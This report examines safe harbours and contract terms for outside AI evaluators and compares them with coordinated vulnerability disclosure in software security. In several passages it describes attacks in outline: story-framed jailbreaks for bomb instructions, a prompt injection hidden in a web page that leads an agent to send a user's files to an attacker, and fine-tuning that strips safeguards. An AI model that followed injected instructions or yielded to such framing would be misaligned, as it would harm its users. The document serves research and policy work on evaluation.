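# Legal protections and standard procedures for third-party AI evaluators, modelled on software security research

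## What are third-party AI evaluators and safe harbours?

A third-party AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or examines its safety practices. Evaluators include university researchers, security professionals, specialist organisations and hobbyists who probe chatbots. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects people from liability or penalties if they meet stated conditions. Many software companies offer one to outsiders who look for security holes in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for the same protection for people who test AI models.

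Evaluation is the general term for this work. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, often by jailbreaking (writing prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). An audit checks a system or a company against a standard. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, uses "third-party AI assessment" as the umbrella term.

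### The case for outside evaluation

Developers test their own models before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that developers cannot understand the risks of such a fast-changing and fast-spreading technology on their own. One reason it gives is that thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose. Those people also know things that a company's staff may not.

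*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists problems that outsiders found in models already on the market. Some outsiders found weaknesses in languages with little training data. Others showed that a customer could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the developer's own paid service, without the developer noticing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), a paper on how people report AI flaws, adds that customers use general-purpose models in ways nobody considered during development, so no amount of testing beforehand will catch everything.

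Another reason for third-party evaluation is trust. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to interpret its own test results favourably, and the public usually has no way to check them. Major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risk in a 2024 index of openness cited by Bommasani and colleagues. Developers accept the need for outside checks, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outside assessors.

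AI developers are better placed than outsiders to run some tests. OpenAI tested how dangerous its freely downloadable gpt-oss models could become if a malicious user retrained them. It did the retraining itself and asked outside experts to criticise the method, because few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the equipment. Outside checks can also achieve little if the rules behind them are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

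### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A system can have a flaw without anyone having attacked it or been harmed. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it invents a criminal record when asked for a biography of a living person, even if its developer never wrote a rule about biographies.

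A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. The usual AI example is prompt injection against an agent, a system that reads web pages or email and then acts for its user. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and the agent treats it as though its user had written it and forwards the user's private files to the attacker. When OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders to report safety and abuse risks, it listed this kind of hijacking first. It asks that the attack work at least half the time, which makes sense for models because they can respond differently to the same input, though it would be an odd condition for ordinary software.

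An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already happened. The agent's weakness exists even if no one exploits it. If a real customer's agent opens such a page and sends away her tax records, that is an incident.

Professions define these terms differently. The FLARE-AI paper, by Longpre and colleagues, uses "vulnerability" for any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes that safety engineers call much the same thing a "hazard". The choice of word can affect where a flaw is reported. Of the 12 reporting systems the paper surveyed, the bounty forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted reports of vulnerabilities, while a separate OpenAI form accepted reports of safety incidents. The invented criminal record doesn't fit neatly into either category until it has harmed someone.

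### Terms of service and usage policies

Most people who test a commercial model do so through an account, and to open one they must accept a contract called the terms of service. A companion document, the usage policy, sets out what customers may and may not do with the models, and it usually forbids much more than the law does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account to lose, though a licence may still set conditions.

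At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a user who breaks the usage policy also breaks the contract. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual customers, require users to comply with the usage policies and let the company suspend or close the account of anyone who breaches them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy as part of the contract. Businesses and programmers who connect to the models directly sign separate terms.

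Both companies' rules cover safety testing. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using the services for "unsolicited safety testing" or for "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI defines neither phrase there. A later passage about training rival models allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits. Researchers can presumably give the model a standard mathematics test, but they cannot tell from the text whether they may check if it refuses dangerous requests.

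Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It prohibits users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products, such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, without prior authorisation from Anthropic. Suppose a researcher tests whether Claude, Anthropic's model, will explain how to build a bomb if the request is presented as part of a story. A single prompt would violate the policy twice, by requesting prohibited weapons content and by trying to bypass a guardrail without authorisation, even if she plans to report the result. Anthropic exempts some security research, but the exemption is in the policy's section on breaking into computer systems, and jailbreaking comes under a different section.

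For that one prompt, Anthropic may warn her, or slow, suspend or end her access. If she publishes and the story embarrasses the company, she may also breach the consumer terms, which forbid conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". She has also agreed to cover the company's losses from any breach. OpenAI's consumer terms require a comparable promise only from businesses and organisations, and only for claims that other people bring.

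Anthropic would not necessarily do any of this. The company invites users to report harmful outputs by email, and it says that triggering one of its automatic blocks is not in itself a violation. But the researcher is relying on the company's discretion, and she has nothing in writing about how the company will use it.

Some people can get permission. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic has programmes that let people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. It is more useful to group evaluators by who has permission and who decides what they may publish than by job title.

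### Four kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Who grants permission | Who controls publication | Protection most needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher with an ordinary account | Nobody; the general terms apply | The researcher | A promise of no suspension and no legal claim |
| Bug-bounty participant | The company, for work inside a published scope | The programme's rules | A clear scope, and cover for honest mistakes at its edge |
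| Contracted pre-release tester | The company, by individual contract | The company, through review and approval | A right to publish unwelcome results |
| Embedded assessor or auditor | The company, by negotiated agreement | Both, in shares that the agreement fixes | Limits on what the company may remove, and secure access |

Take the bomb story again, assume that it works, and give the discovery to each of these people in turn.

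The independent researcher can publish whenever she likes, but her test broke the company's rules, and a suspended account would stop her other projects too. She needs the company to promise not to suspend her account or take legal action against her over the test.

Bug-bounty participants are invited to look only for certain things. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme, though it occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. The same prompt might therefore earn a reward in one programme and count as a breach outside it. Participants benefit from a scope they can understand before they start, and some tolerance if they accidentally go outside it.

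A contracted tester works on a model before its public release, under a contract that authorises her to attack it. She has little reason to worry about suspension, but she may not be free to publish. OpenAI has its pre-release testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has released treat a model's outputs as confidential if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. OpenAI pays testers who want payment and says that payment never depends on the results. Evaluators have published substantial reports under these terms, including one on GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Still, if OpenAI withheld approval for the bomb story, a promise not to suspend the tester's account would not help her publish it.

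An embedded assessor works inside the company and is meant to have access close to an employee's, though actual access can be narrower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive. An embedded assessor may still learn something the others cannot, such as that staff already knew about the bomb story and managers released the model anyway. Because his finding rests on confidential material, the company has a legitimate interest in controlling part of what he writes and an obvious temptation to control the rest. Control over publication is usually split. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public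 facts could be published, and METR wrote the report. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has six staff starting a four-month placement at OpenAI. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can use that explanation to judge how much a clean report is worth.

These categories overlap, and one organisation can fit several rows of the table in the same year. The term "third-party" is also used inconsistently. Bommasani and colleagues reserve it for people with no commercial tie to the developer and call contracted testers "second-party", while OpenAI calls its contracted testers third parties. All four kinds of evaluator qualify under the wider usage, but they are not equally independent. Those with the most access have usually agreed to the most contractual restrictions.

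Whistleblower laws may leave some insiders unprotected. Most such laws in the private sector cover employees, and Bommasani and colleagues treat whether to extend them to contractors as an open question for AI policy.

### Two meanings of "safe harbour"

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues call for two protections for good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company commits not to bring legal claims against them. Under a technical safe harbour, it commits not to suspend or restrict their accounts. With only one of these commitments, researchers could still face legal threats or lose the accounts they need.

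The paper bases its definition of "good faith" on one that the United States Department of Justice published in 2022 for computer security. That definition covers testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, where the tester uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. The paper extends it to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows, which includes both the bomb story and the invented criminal record.

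Lawmakers and companies also use "safe harbour" for a rule that shields developers rather than evaluators. Under such a rule, a company that follows a recognised standard or passes an outside assessment faces less liability or lighter regulation. Bommasani and colleagues include a footnote to distinguish proposals of this kind from the safe harbour they recommend, which protects third-party researchers.

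The two arrangements are easily confused because evaluators can appear in both. Some current proposals would have private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, certify that a model meets certain requirements. If a legislature attached legal protection to the certificate, it would protect the developer rather than the outside evaluator who did the work. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of this sort of risk when it says that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

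Safe harbours for researchers and safe harbours for developers differ in who gives up a legal claim. A developer that promises not to sue a researcher gives up its own claim, and it can do so at any time by adding a paragraph to its terms. When a law shields a developer that has met a standard, the claims given up belong to people its product may later injure, or to the public authorities that would have acted for them. No company can give up those claims on their behalf, so a safe harbour for developers has to come from a legislature or a regulator.

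## What discourages independent AI evaluation?

A researcher who tests a commercial model without permission may lose her account and could, in principle, face a legal claim. Most of the evidence on how these risks affect research comes from the 2024 paper in which Longpre and 22 colleagues compared the policies of seven developers and described their own experiences and those of people they worked with. Developers have since rewritten their terms and opened new programmes for testers, so part of the paper's account is out of date.

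### Seven developers in 2024

The seven companies were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection (maker of the chatbot Pi) and Midjourney (maker of an image generator). All had a usage policy, but they differed in what else they offered researchers.

| Developer | Access beyond ordinary outputs | Bug bounty | Safe harbour | Way to appeal a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's scores for its five likeliest next words | Yes | Security, and some model safety research | Yes |
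| Google | None | Yes | None | None |
| Anthropic | None | None | Security only | None |
| Meta | The whole model, as a download | Yes | Security only | None |
| Cohere | None | None | Permission to test, but no legal promise | None |
| Inflection | None | None | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None | None | Yes |

The security safe harbours covered conventional problems such as unauthorised access to an account or another customer's chats, but did not protect researchers who got a model to write hate speech. Anthropic and Meta also kept "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so the company that might bring a claim would also decide whether the safe harbour applied.

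After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbour in January 2024 to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The authors still found the scope ambiguous. Cohere gave broader permission for the testing itself, allowing adversarial attacks on its models if the tester immediately reported any output that broke Cohere's rules and used that output only to document the attack.

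Researchers also had trouble finding out how companies enforced their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic described their enforcement methods in some detail, and Google and Inflection gave users some explanation when they blocked a request, but none of the seven companies did both.

The signatories of the March 2024 open letter, published with the paper, pointed out that people who test ordinary software for security holes have company safe harbours, settled customs for disclosure and a Justice Department policy against prosecuting them, while people who test AI models for safety had nothing comparable. The number of signatures shows that many people in the field wanted protection, but not how much research the lack of it had prevented.

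*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Six of the researchers who had written the paper a year earlier wrote the brief, and it draws on the same review of seven developers, not a second, independent survey. Many AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. According to the brief, some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few did much to encourage safety research.

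### Suspended accounts and legal threats

Longpre and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withhold the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell what the researchers had asked the models to do, or whether the companies knew the accounts were being used for research.

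The exception is a case that cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and artist Reid Southen described in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. They had found that Midjourney could produce close copies of copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. The cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. Southen is also one of the 2024 paper's 23 authors, so its only detailed example comes from someone who was asking for a change in policy.

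Midjourney also changed its terms. The December 2023 version warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher testing whether an image generator copies films has to ask it for images that may infringe. The licence for Meta's Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual-property litigation. Copyright test results can support a lawsuit against the developer, so developers have a financial reason to discourage such tests in particular.

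The 2024 paper and the Stanford brief do not describe any AI developer suing a good-faith evaluator, or threatening an individual evaluator with legal action over a safety test. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), which compares five developers' contracts, does not describe any either.

The nearest case is the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. OpenAI responded in part by alleging that the paper had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its case, as Longpre and colleagues noted when they announced the open letter. This was not a claim against a safety researcher, since the Times was gathering evidence for its own lawsuit and OpenAI made the allegation as a defendant. The episode still gave researchers some reason to worry, because a developer had told a court that prompting its model in unwelcome ways was hacking.

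AI companies' contracts still allow legal action against evaluators. OpenAI's terms for individual customers send most disputes to private arbitration, but they let the company seek a court order to stop unauthorised use. Software companies have also used anti-hacking law against security researchers. For people testing AI models, however, the documented cases involve losing an account rather than facing legal action.

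### How researchers respond

Longpre and colleagues write that these risks lead people to avoid testing, since a suspension would stop their other projects too. They add that many researchers wait until someone else has tested a system without being punished, and then keep their own work within the same limits.

Fear of suspension may also affect which systems people study. At the time, most outside testing was of Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Llama required no account, and OpenAI often didn't enforce its rules. Fear of suspension would explain this pattern, but so would convenience, since Llama's users could inspect the model's internals and ChatGPT was the chatbot most of the public used.

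Other researchers do the tests but hold back the results because they do not know whether a developer will object if they publish their findings, methods or prompts. Some share the work only with a few personal contacts, and others delay publication, especially of the most sensitive results. Outsiders then can't repeat the tests, and the public learns of problems late. Some of this caution would be sensible even with full legal protection, since it is dangerous to publish a prompt that gets a model to produce weapons instructions. But researchers have no agreed rule for deciding which results are too dangerous to publish, or even for whether to notify the developer first.

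A third response is to choose a safer subject. Researchers may study mild prompt attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images, because a disturbing picture is more likely to cause trouble with the company or their peers. Contract terms unrelated to jailbreaking can have the same effect. Davidson and colleagues found that Anthropic barred most uses of its models to infer people's emotions, and that OpenAI barred profiling people by their behaviour or personal traits. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, all restricted passing a chatbot off as a human. Psychologists studying how people react to an undisclosed chatbot would have to break these terms. Davidson and colleagues also say that companies and public bodies are starting to try out AI in job interviews and police interviews, while the terms of some models bar academics from testing these uses.

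Researchers can avoid these problems by getting a developer's permission, but developers seem to grant it more readily to people with connections. The 2024 paper reports a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to join its programmes. Applicants without contacts sometimes received no answer. The paper acknowledges that a backlog and too few staff may have been part of the cause. It gives no acceptance rates, so the impression could be right or could come mostly from disappointed applicants.

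These observations all come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors call the sample imperfect because it consists of people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who decided against it, could not get access or feared legal liability. The paper may therefore understate the problem. It may also overstate it, because the people in the sample wanted companies to change their policies and had reason to dwell on bad experiences. The paper does not give the number of people who reported each effect.

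Outside research continued despite the terms. The paper cites about 20 published studies of weaknesses in released models, several by its own authors. They include automated methods for writing jailbreaks and attacks that rely on ordinary persuasion. Much of this work broke the developers' rules, at least formally. But no one can tell from a list of published studies how many others were never started.

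Some evidence from research on social media suggests that the number of researchers deterred could be large. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report in the technology news site Ars Technica that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them. They have no similar count for AI. A survey of people who had abandoned or redesigned AI tests would help, as would figures from developers on how many researchers they suspend and how many win their appeals. Davidson and colleagues say that their conclusions about research need to be checked by interviewing the affected researchers.

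### Why developers write strict terms

Developers have a good reason to restrict testing, because an honest tester and a misuser can look alike. A researcher who disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a story may send the same words as someone who wants to build the bomb. The researcher may even look worse, because she might send several hundred versions in an afternoon to find out how reliably the trick works.

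A tester can trigger an automated penalty before anyone at the company has considered why she sent the prompt. A developer with millions of users can't ask each of them what they intend. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company uses automated systems to analyse what users write and how they behave, and that it revokes access when it detects someone who may be planning violence. Some filters work while the model is still handling the request. *Red Teaming*, the testing policy of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many developers' models, says these filters apply even to customers who have arranged for nobody to store their prompts.

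A general exemption for "research" would not solve this, because a misuser could claim it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers and misusers apart is the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts, though they believe independent bodies such as universities could help. They also point out that strict terms are likely to deter researchers rather than misusers. A university researcher has an employer, other projects and a professional reputation to consider, while someone planning a crime has little reason to care about a breach of contract.

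Developers have trouble telling good-faith researchers from people misusing their models, but this justifies suspending accounts better than it justifies suing. A developer may need to block a suspicious account within minutes, when it knows almost nothing about the user. It has much longer to decide whether to sue, and can use that time to find out who the user is and what they did with the results. A developer could therefore promise not to sue good-faith researchers without weakening its monitoring for misuse.

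### Terms and programmes in 2026

OpenAI's written rules on safety testing have become stricter since the 2024 paper. An earlier version of its usage policy, probably from January 2024, prohibited users from circumventing safeguards, with two exceptions. One was for work that OpenAI supported, such as that of its invited testers. The other was for research that followed the company's policy on sharing and publication, whether or not OpenAI had invited it. This version survives in an undated copy on WiredWhite AI's website.

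OpenAI had replaced that approach by October 2025. A saved copy of its policy from that month contains the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" that is in force today. OpenAI's summary of its latest revision, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not list safety testing among the changes. The current policy has no general exception for research. It allows only partners that OpenAI approves case by case, and OpenAI may require written terms for that approval.

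An earlier version of the rules for OpenAI's security bounty, which runs on the Bugcrowd platform, may still help researchers. It extended safe harbour to "model issues research", so people who studied jailbreaks within the rules had protection, although they earned no reward. The rules also took precedence over any conflicting agreement. If those clauses remain in force, a researcher could argue that they override the newer ban on unsolicited testing. She would have to keep her findings confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report.

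OpenAI treats security testing differently from safety testing. On its security page, the company invites anyone acting in good faith to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and report them, but it does not mention safety testing. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour from its policy for assigning CVE numbers, the standard public labels for known software vulnerabilities, and sends people who find such problems to separate channels.

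OpenAI has added some paid routes for safety work, including a public safety bounty, but it still handles jailbreaks through private programmes. Its *Bio bug bounty* now pays $50,000, up from $25,000, for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all of the company's biosafety tests. The *Red Teaming Network* is another route, but OpenAI commissions the work and chooses which members to call on. Some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

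A researcher who loses an OpenAI account can appeal to the company's support team, but OpenAI's terms set no deadline for a decision and provide for no outside reviewer. Becoming a business customer would not have given her permission to bypass OpenAI's safety mitigations. An earlier version of the company's services agreement prohibited this in much the same words as the consumer terms.

Anthropic had no bug bounty in the 2024 comparison, but it now runs one for safety flaws through HackerOne, which manages bounties for other firms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks in models that have its "ASL-3" protections, which are stricter safeguards for more capable systems. It also aims to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. Testers outside the programme still need Anthropic's authorisation to try to bypass its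 safeguards.

Anthropic's policy is more welcoming to security researchers, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that they may test only to find a reportable vulnerability and must do no more than is needed to prove it exists. Anthropic supports their right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing. HackerOne has drawn up a voluntary safe harbour that would extend similar protection to AI research more broadly. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy on security research does not necessarily cover all AI research.

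The best evidence on Google and xAI comes from Davidson and colleagues, who compared the two companies' November 2025 terms with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. All five companies prohibited some form of "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would rule out red teaming, even when it is useful. They studied only the wording, so their findings don't show how likely any of the companies is to act against a researcher.

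Google's rules were also hard to find. The authors could not find one policy that covered Gemini, Google's main model. They found a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, separate terms for programmers who use Gemini, and broader terms for all of Google's programming services. A cautious researcher would have to read all three and guess which applied. The wording was often vague, so she might still not know whether her test was allowed.

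Davidson and colleagues did not examine Meta. In 2024, researchers could download Llama 2 and test it without an account, but Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta could withdraw the right to use a model even after someone had downloaded it.

Buying access through a reseller does not get around the developers' rules either. OpenRouter calls red teaming valuable but forbids it without prior approval, because most developers' terms do not support it. Applicants must list the models they want to test, their techniques and their timetable. Approval usually takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion. OpenRouter also has to protect its own access, because resellers now need OpenAI's approval. Customers who test without permission risk a ban from the entire platform, so a researcher who tests one developer's model could lose access to every model OpenRouter sells.

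## How does software security protect researchers and handle disclosure?

Security researchers once worked under the same uncertainty, and some faced legal action. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened the research group SnoSoft with anti-hacking and copyright law after a member published code that exploited a flaw in the company's Tru64 operating system, but it soon backed down. In 2005 Cisco sued the researcher Michael Lynn over a conference talk on weaknesses in its routers, and he settled by agreeing not to discuss the material further. In 2008 Boston's transit authority won a temporary court order that stopped three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards. The court lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended.

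### From secrecy to deadlines

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about when the public should learn of a flaw. Vendors, the companies or volunteer projects that make software, generally wanted flaws kept secret until they had a fix. Supporters of full disclosure published everything immediately, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, to help users protect themselves and to put some pressure on vendors. Vendors objected that attackers also read these lists.

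Some people still knew about flaws before they were made public. In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a developer quotes a colleague's note in 1990s source code. The note records that the two discussed an attack half a year before anyone described it on a public mailing list.

The compromise was to tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. An early version came from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It argues that without a dependable route to publication, people who find flaws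 often feel they must go public to force the vendor to act.

Many people still call coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure". In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC rejects that term as too vague and prefers "coordinated", which describes a negotiation over dates without judging anyone's character.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in any company's software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. Before that, researchers waited for vendors to fix flaws without setting a deadline. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team now tells each vendor that it will publish the details after 90 days if there is no fix. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes 30 days after the release, so that users have a chance to install it. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the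 team shortens the 90-day deadline to seven days.

Companies use a vulnerability disclosure policy to tell outside researchers which systems they may test, which methods they may use and where to send reports. Many companies also promise not to sue researchers who follow the policy, and HackerOne offers standard wording for this promise. The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers only criminal prosecution, so researchers still depend on each company's promise for protection from private lawsuits.

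### Who does what

The finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, usually the same person, tells the vendor. The vendor writes the fix, but someone else, such as a hospital or a phone maker, often has to install it. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls this last group deployers.

CERT/CC coordinates between the reporter and vendor when they need help, and other countries have similar bodies, such as Japan's JPCERT/CC. When deciding whether to take a case, it considers how serious the flaw is and whether its involvement would add anything. If a vendor disputes its assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement alongside its own.

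The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the United States government's civilian networks, and CERT/CC forwards reports about federal websites to it. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which gave outsiders a lawful way to test many government systems.

CISA has also long paid for the CVE list, which a non-profit called MITRE runs. The list gives each flaw a shared number, so a researcher, a vendor and a hospital's technicians can be sure they mean the same one. Many vendors and security companies can assign numbers themselves. CERT/CC prefers vendors to number flaws in their own products, but assigns the numbers itself if they can't or won't.

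Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd take in reports, handle payments, and often do triage, deciding which reports are real and urgent. The Zero Day Initiative instead buys reports from finders and takes them to the vendors itself.

Two voluntary international standards describe how vendors should handle reports of security flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, which tells users about the flaw and the fix. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work between those steps, when staff confirm the flaw and prepare the fix. Both standards leave the timetable to the parties.

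### One flaw from report to publication

*Multiple Brother Devices* (2025), from the security company Rapid7, describes eight vulnerabilities that its researcher Stephen Fewer found in Brother office printers. The worst involved the default administrator password, which Brother's factories calculated from each printer's serial number. Fewer worked out the calculation, which meant that anyone with the serial number could compute the default password. Another of the eight flaws let a stranger read the serial number over the network.

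| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Private report | Rapid7 contacted Brother |
| 10 May 2024 | Acknowledgement | Brother confirmed that it had the report |
| 4 June 2024 | Reproduction | Rapid7 answered Brother's technical questions |
| 5–26 July 2024 | Coordination | Brother moved all communication to JPCERT/CC, which opened a case and suggested publishing in May 2025 |
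| 5 November 2024 | Identifiers | Rapid7 supplied eight reserved CVE numbers |
| 5–21 March 2025 | Check of the fixes | Brother asked Rapid7 to test fixes for seven flaws, and Rapid7 confirmed that they worked |
| 25 June 2025 | Publication | Rapid7 published its findings on the agreed date |

The password flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for severity. Brother could not fully fix it with a software update, because the passwords were already set in machines it had sold. It changed its manufacturing process and told existing owners how to protect themselves.

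In October 2024, before the flaws were announced, Rapid7 noticed that an update for one model already repaired several of them. An attacker can often work out what a vendor repaired by comparing the old and new versions of a program, so Rapid7 asked whether the announcement date should change. JPCERT/CC kept to June 2025. Some finders would not have waited. The security company VulnCheck, for example, treats any published patch as public disclosure under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

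Publication took nearly 14 months. A 90-day deadline can instead lead to publication before a fix is available, as happened with a flaw in BigWave, a driver (software that controls a piece of hardware) on Google's Pixel phones. A Project Zero researcher found the flaw in less than a day, using an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to develop. According to Google Project Zero (2026), the team reported it on 20 June 2025, and Google first rated it Moderate, then raised the rating to High on 18 September. Project Zero published the next day, when the 90 days had run out. Pixel owners received a fix on 6 January 2026, 109 days after publication.

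Google's researchers had exposed the company's own customers to a known flaw for more than three months. A firm deadline can have this result, but the team's threat to publish would be hard to believe if it made an exception for its employer. The pressure may have had some effect. When the team reported a flaw of the same kind in the Pixel 10 that November, Google rated it High and patched it in 71 days (Google Project Zero, 2026).

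### Silent vendors and shared flaws

If a vendor does not answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC tries to reach the vendor itself and starts planning to publish 45 days after its first attempt. Meanwhile, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it tries to warn other companies that build the software into their products, and it reminds the vendor before publishing. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish an advisory after 15 business days of silence and gives a vendor that replies 120 days.

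Flaws that affect several vendors are harder to manage because the vendors need different amounts of time, and the first to release a patch may reveal the flaw to attackers before the others are ready. The Brother flaws affected 748 models from five companies. JPCERT/CC sent Rapid7 the details of six Konica Minolta models only on the day of publication, and Toshiba Tec's entry in the Japanese public notice of the flaws changed as late as September (JVN, 2025).

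In another case, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found that some graphics processors let one program read data that another had left in memory, including a chatbot's answers. From September 2023 they worked through CERT/CC to alert seven manufacturers, and published their findings in January 2024. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes repeated attempts to contact Apple through CERT/CC. Koo and Sarvepalli record in CERT/CC's notice that the centre also brought in the Khronos Group, which maintains technical standards for programming these chips. A researcher working alone would have struggled to keep so many parties to one timetable.

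Open-source projects often keep flaws private for a much shorter time. Companies that distribute versions of Linux have a private mailing list for upcoming fixes. Openwall's records show that in spring 2025, members kept a flaw in the compression software xz private for about three days and one in the networking library c-ares for about one day. Keeping a flaw secret for long would be hard because so many people belong to such a list.

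Even after the original vendor has a fix, users may wait months for the companies in between to pass it on. To shorten this delay, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that the notice lets companies further down the chain prepare. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

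### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

The best-known study supports the idea that publicizing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors patched public flaws and those still private. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public.

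The evidence is observational, and finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had released. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first.

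After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private, or 63% longer in a revised model. Both models fitted the data poorly. The 35% figure also seems to have the wrong sign, because the combined coefficient for private disclosure is positive, and in this kind of model a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. The reanalysis therefore does not clearly support Arora and colleagues, and it shows how much the result depends on which flaws become public.

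Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of the team's reports, gives more recent figures. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of the reports the team made that year, 54 of them within 90 days. Half took 42 days or less. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

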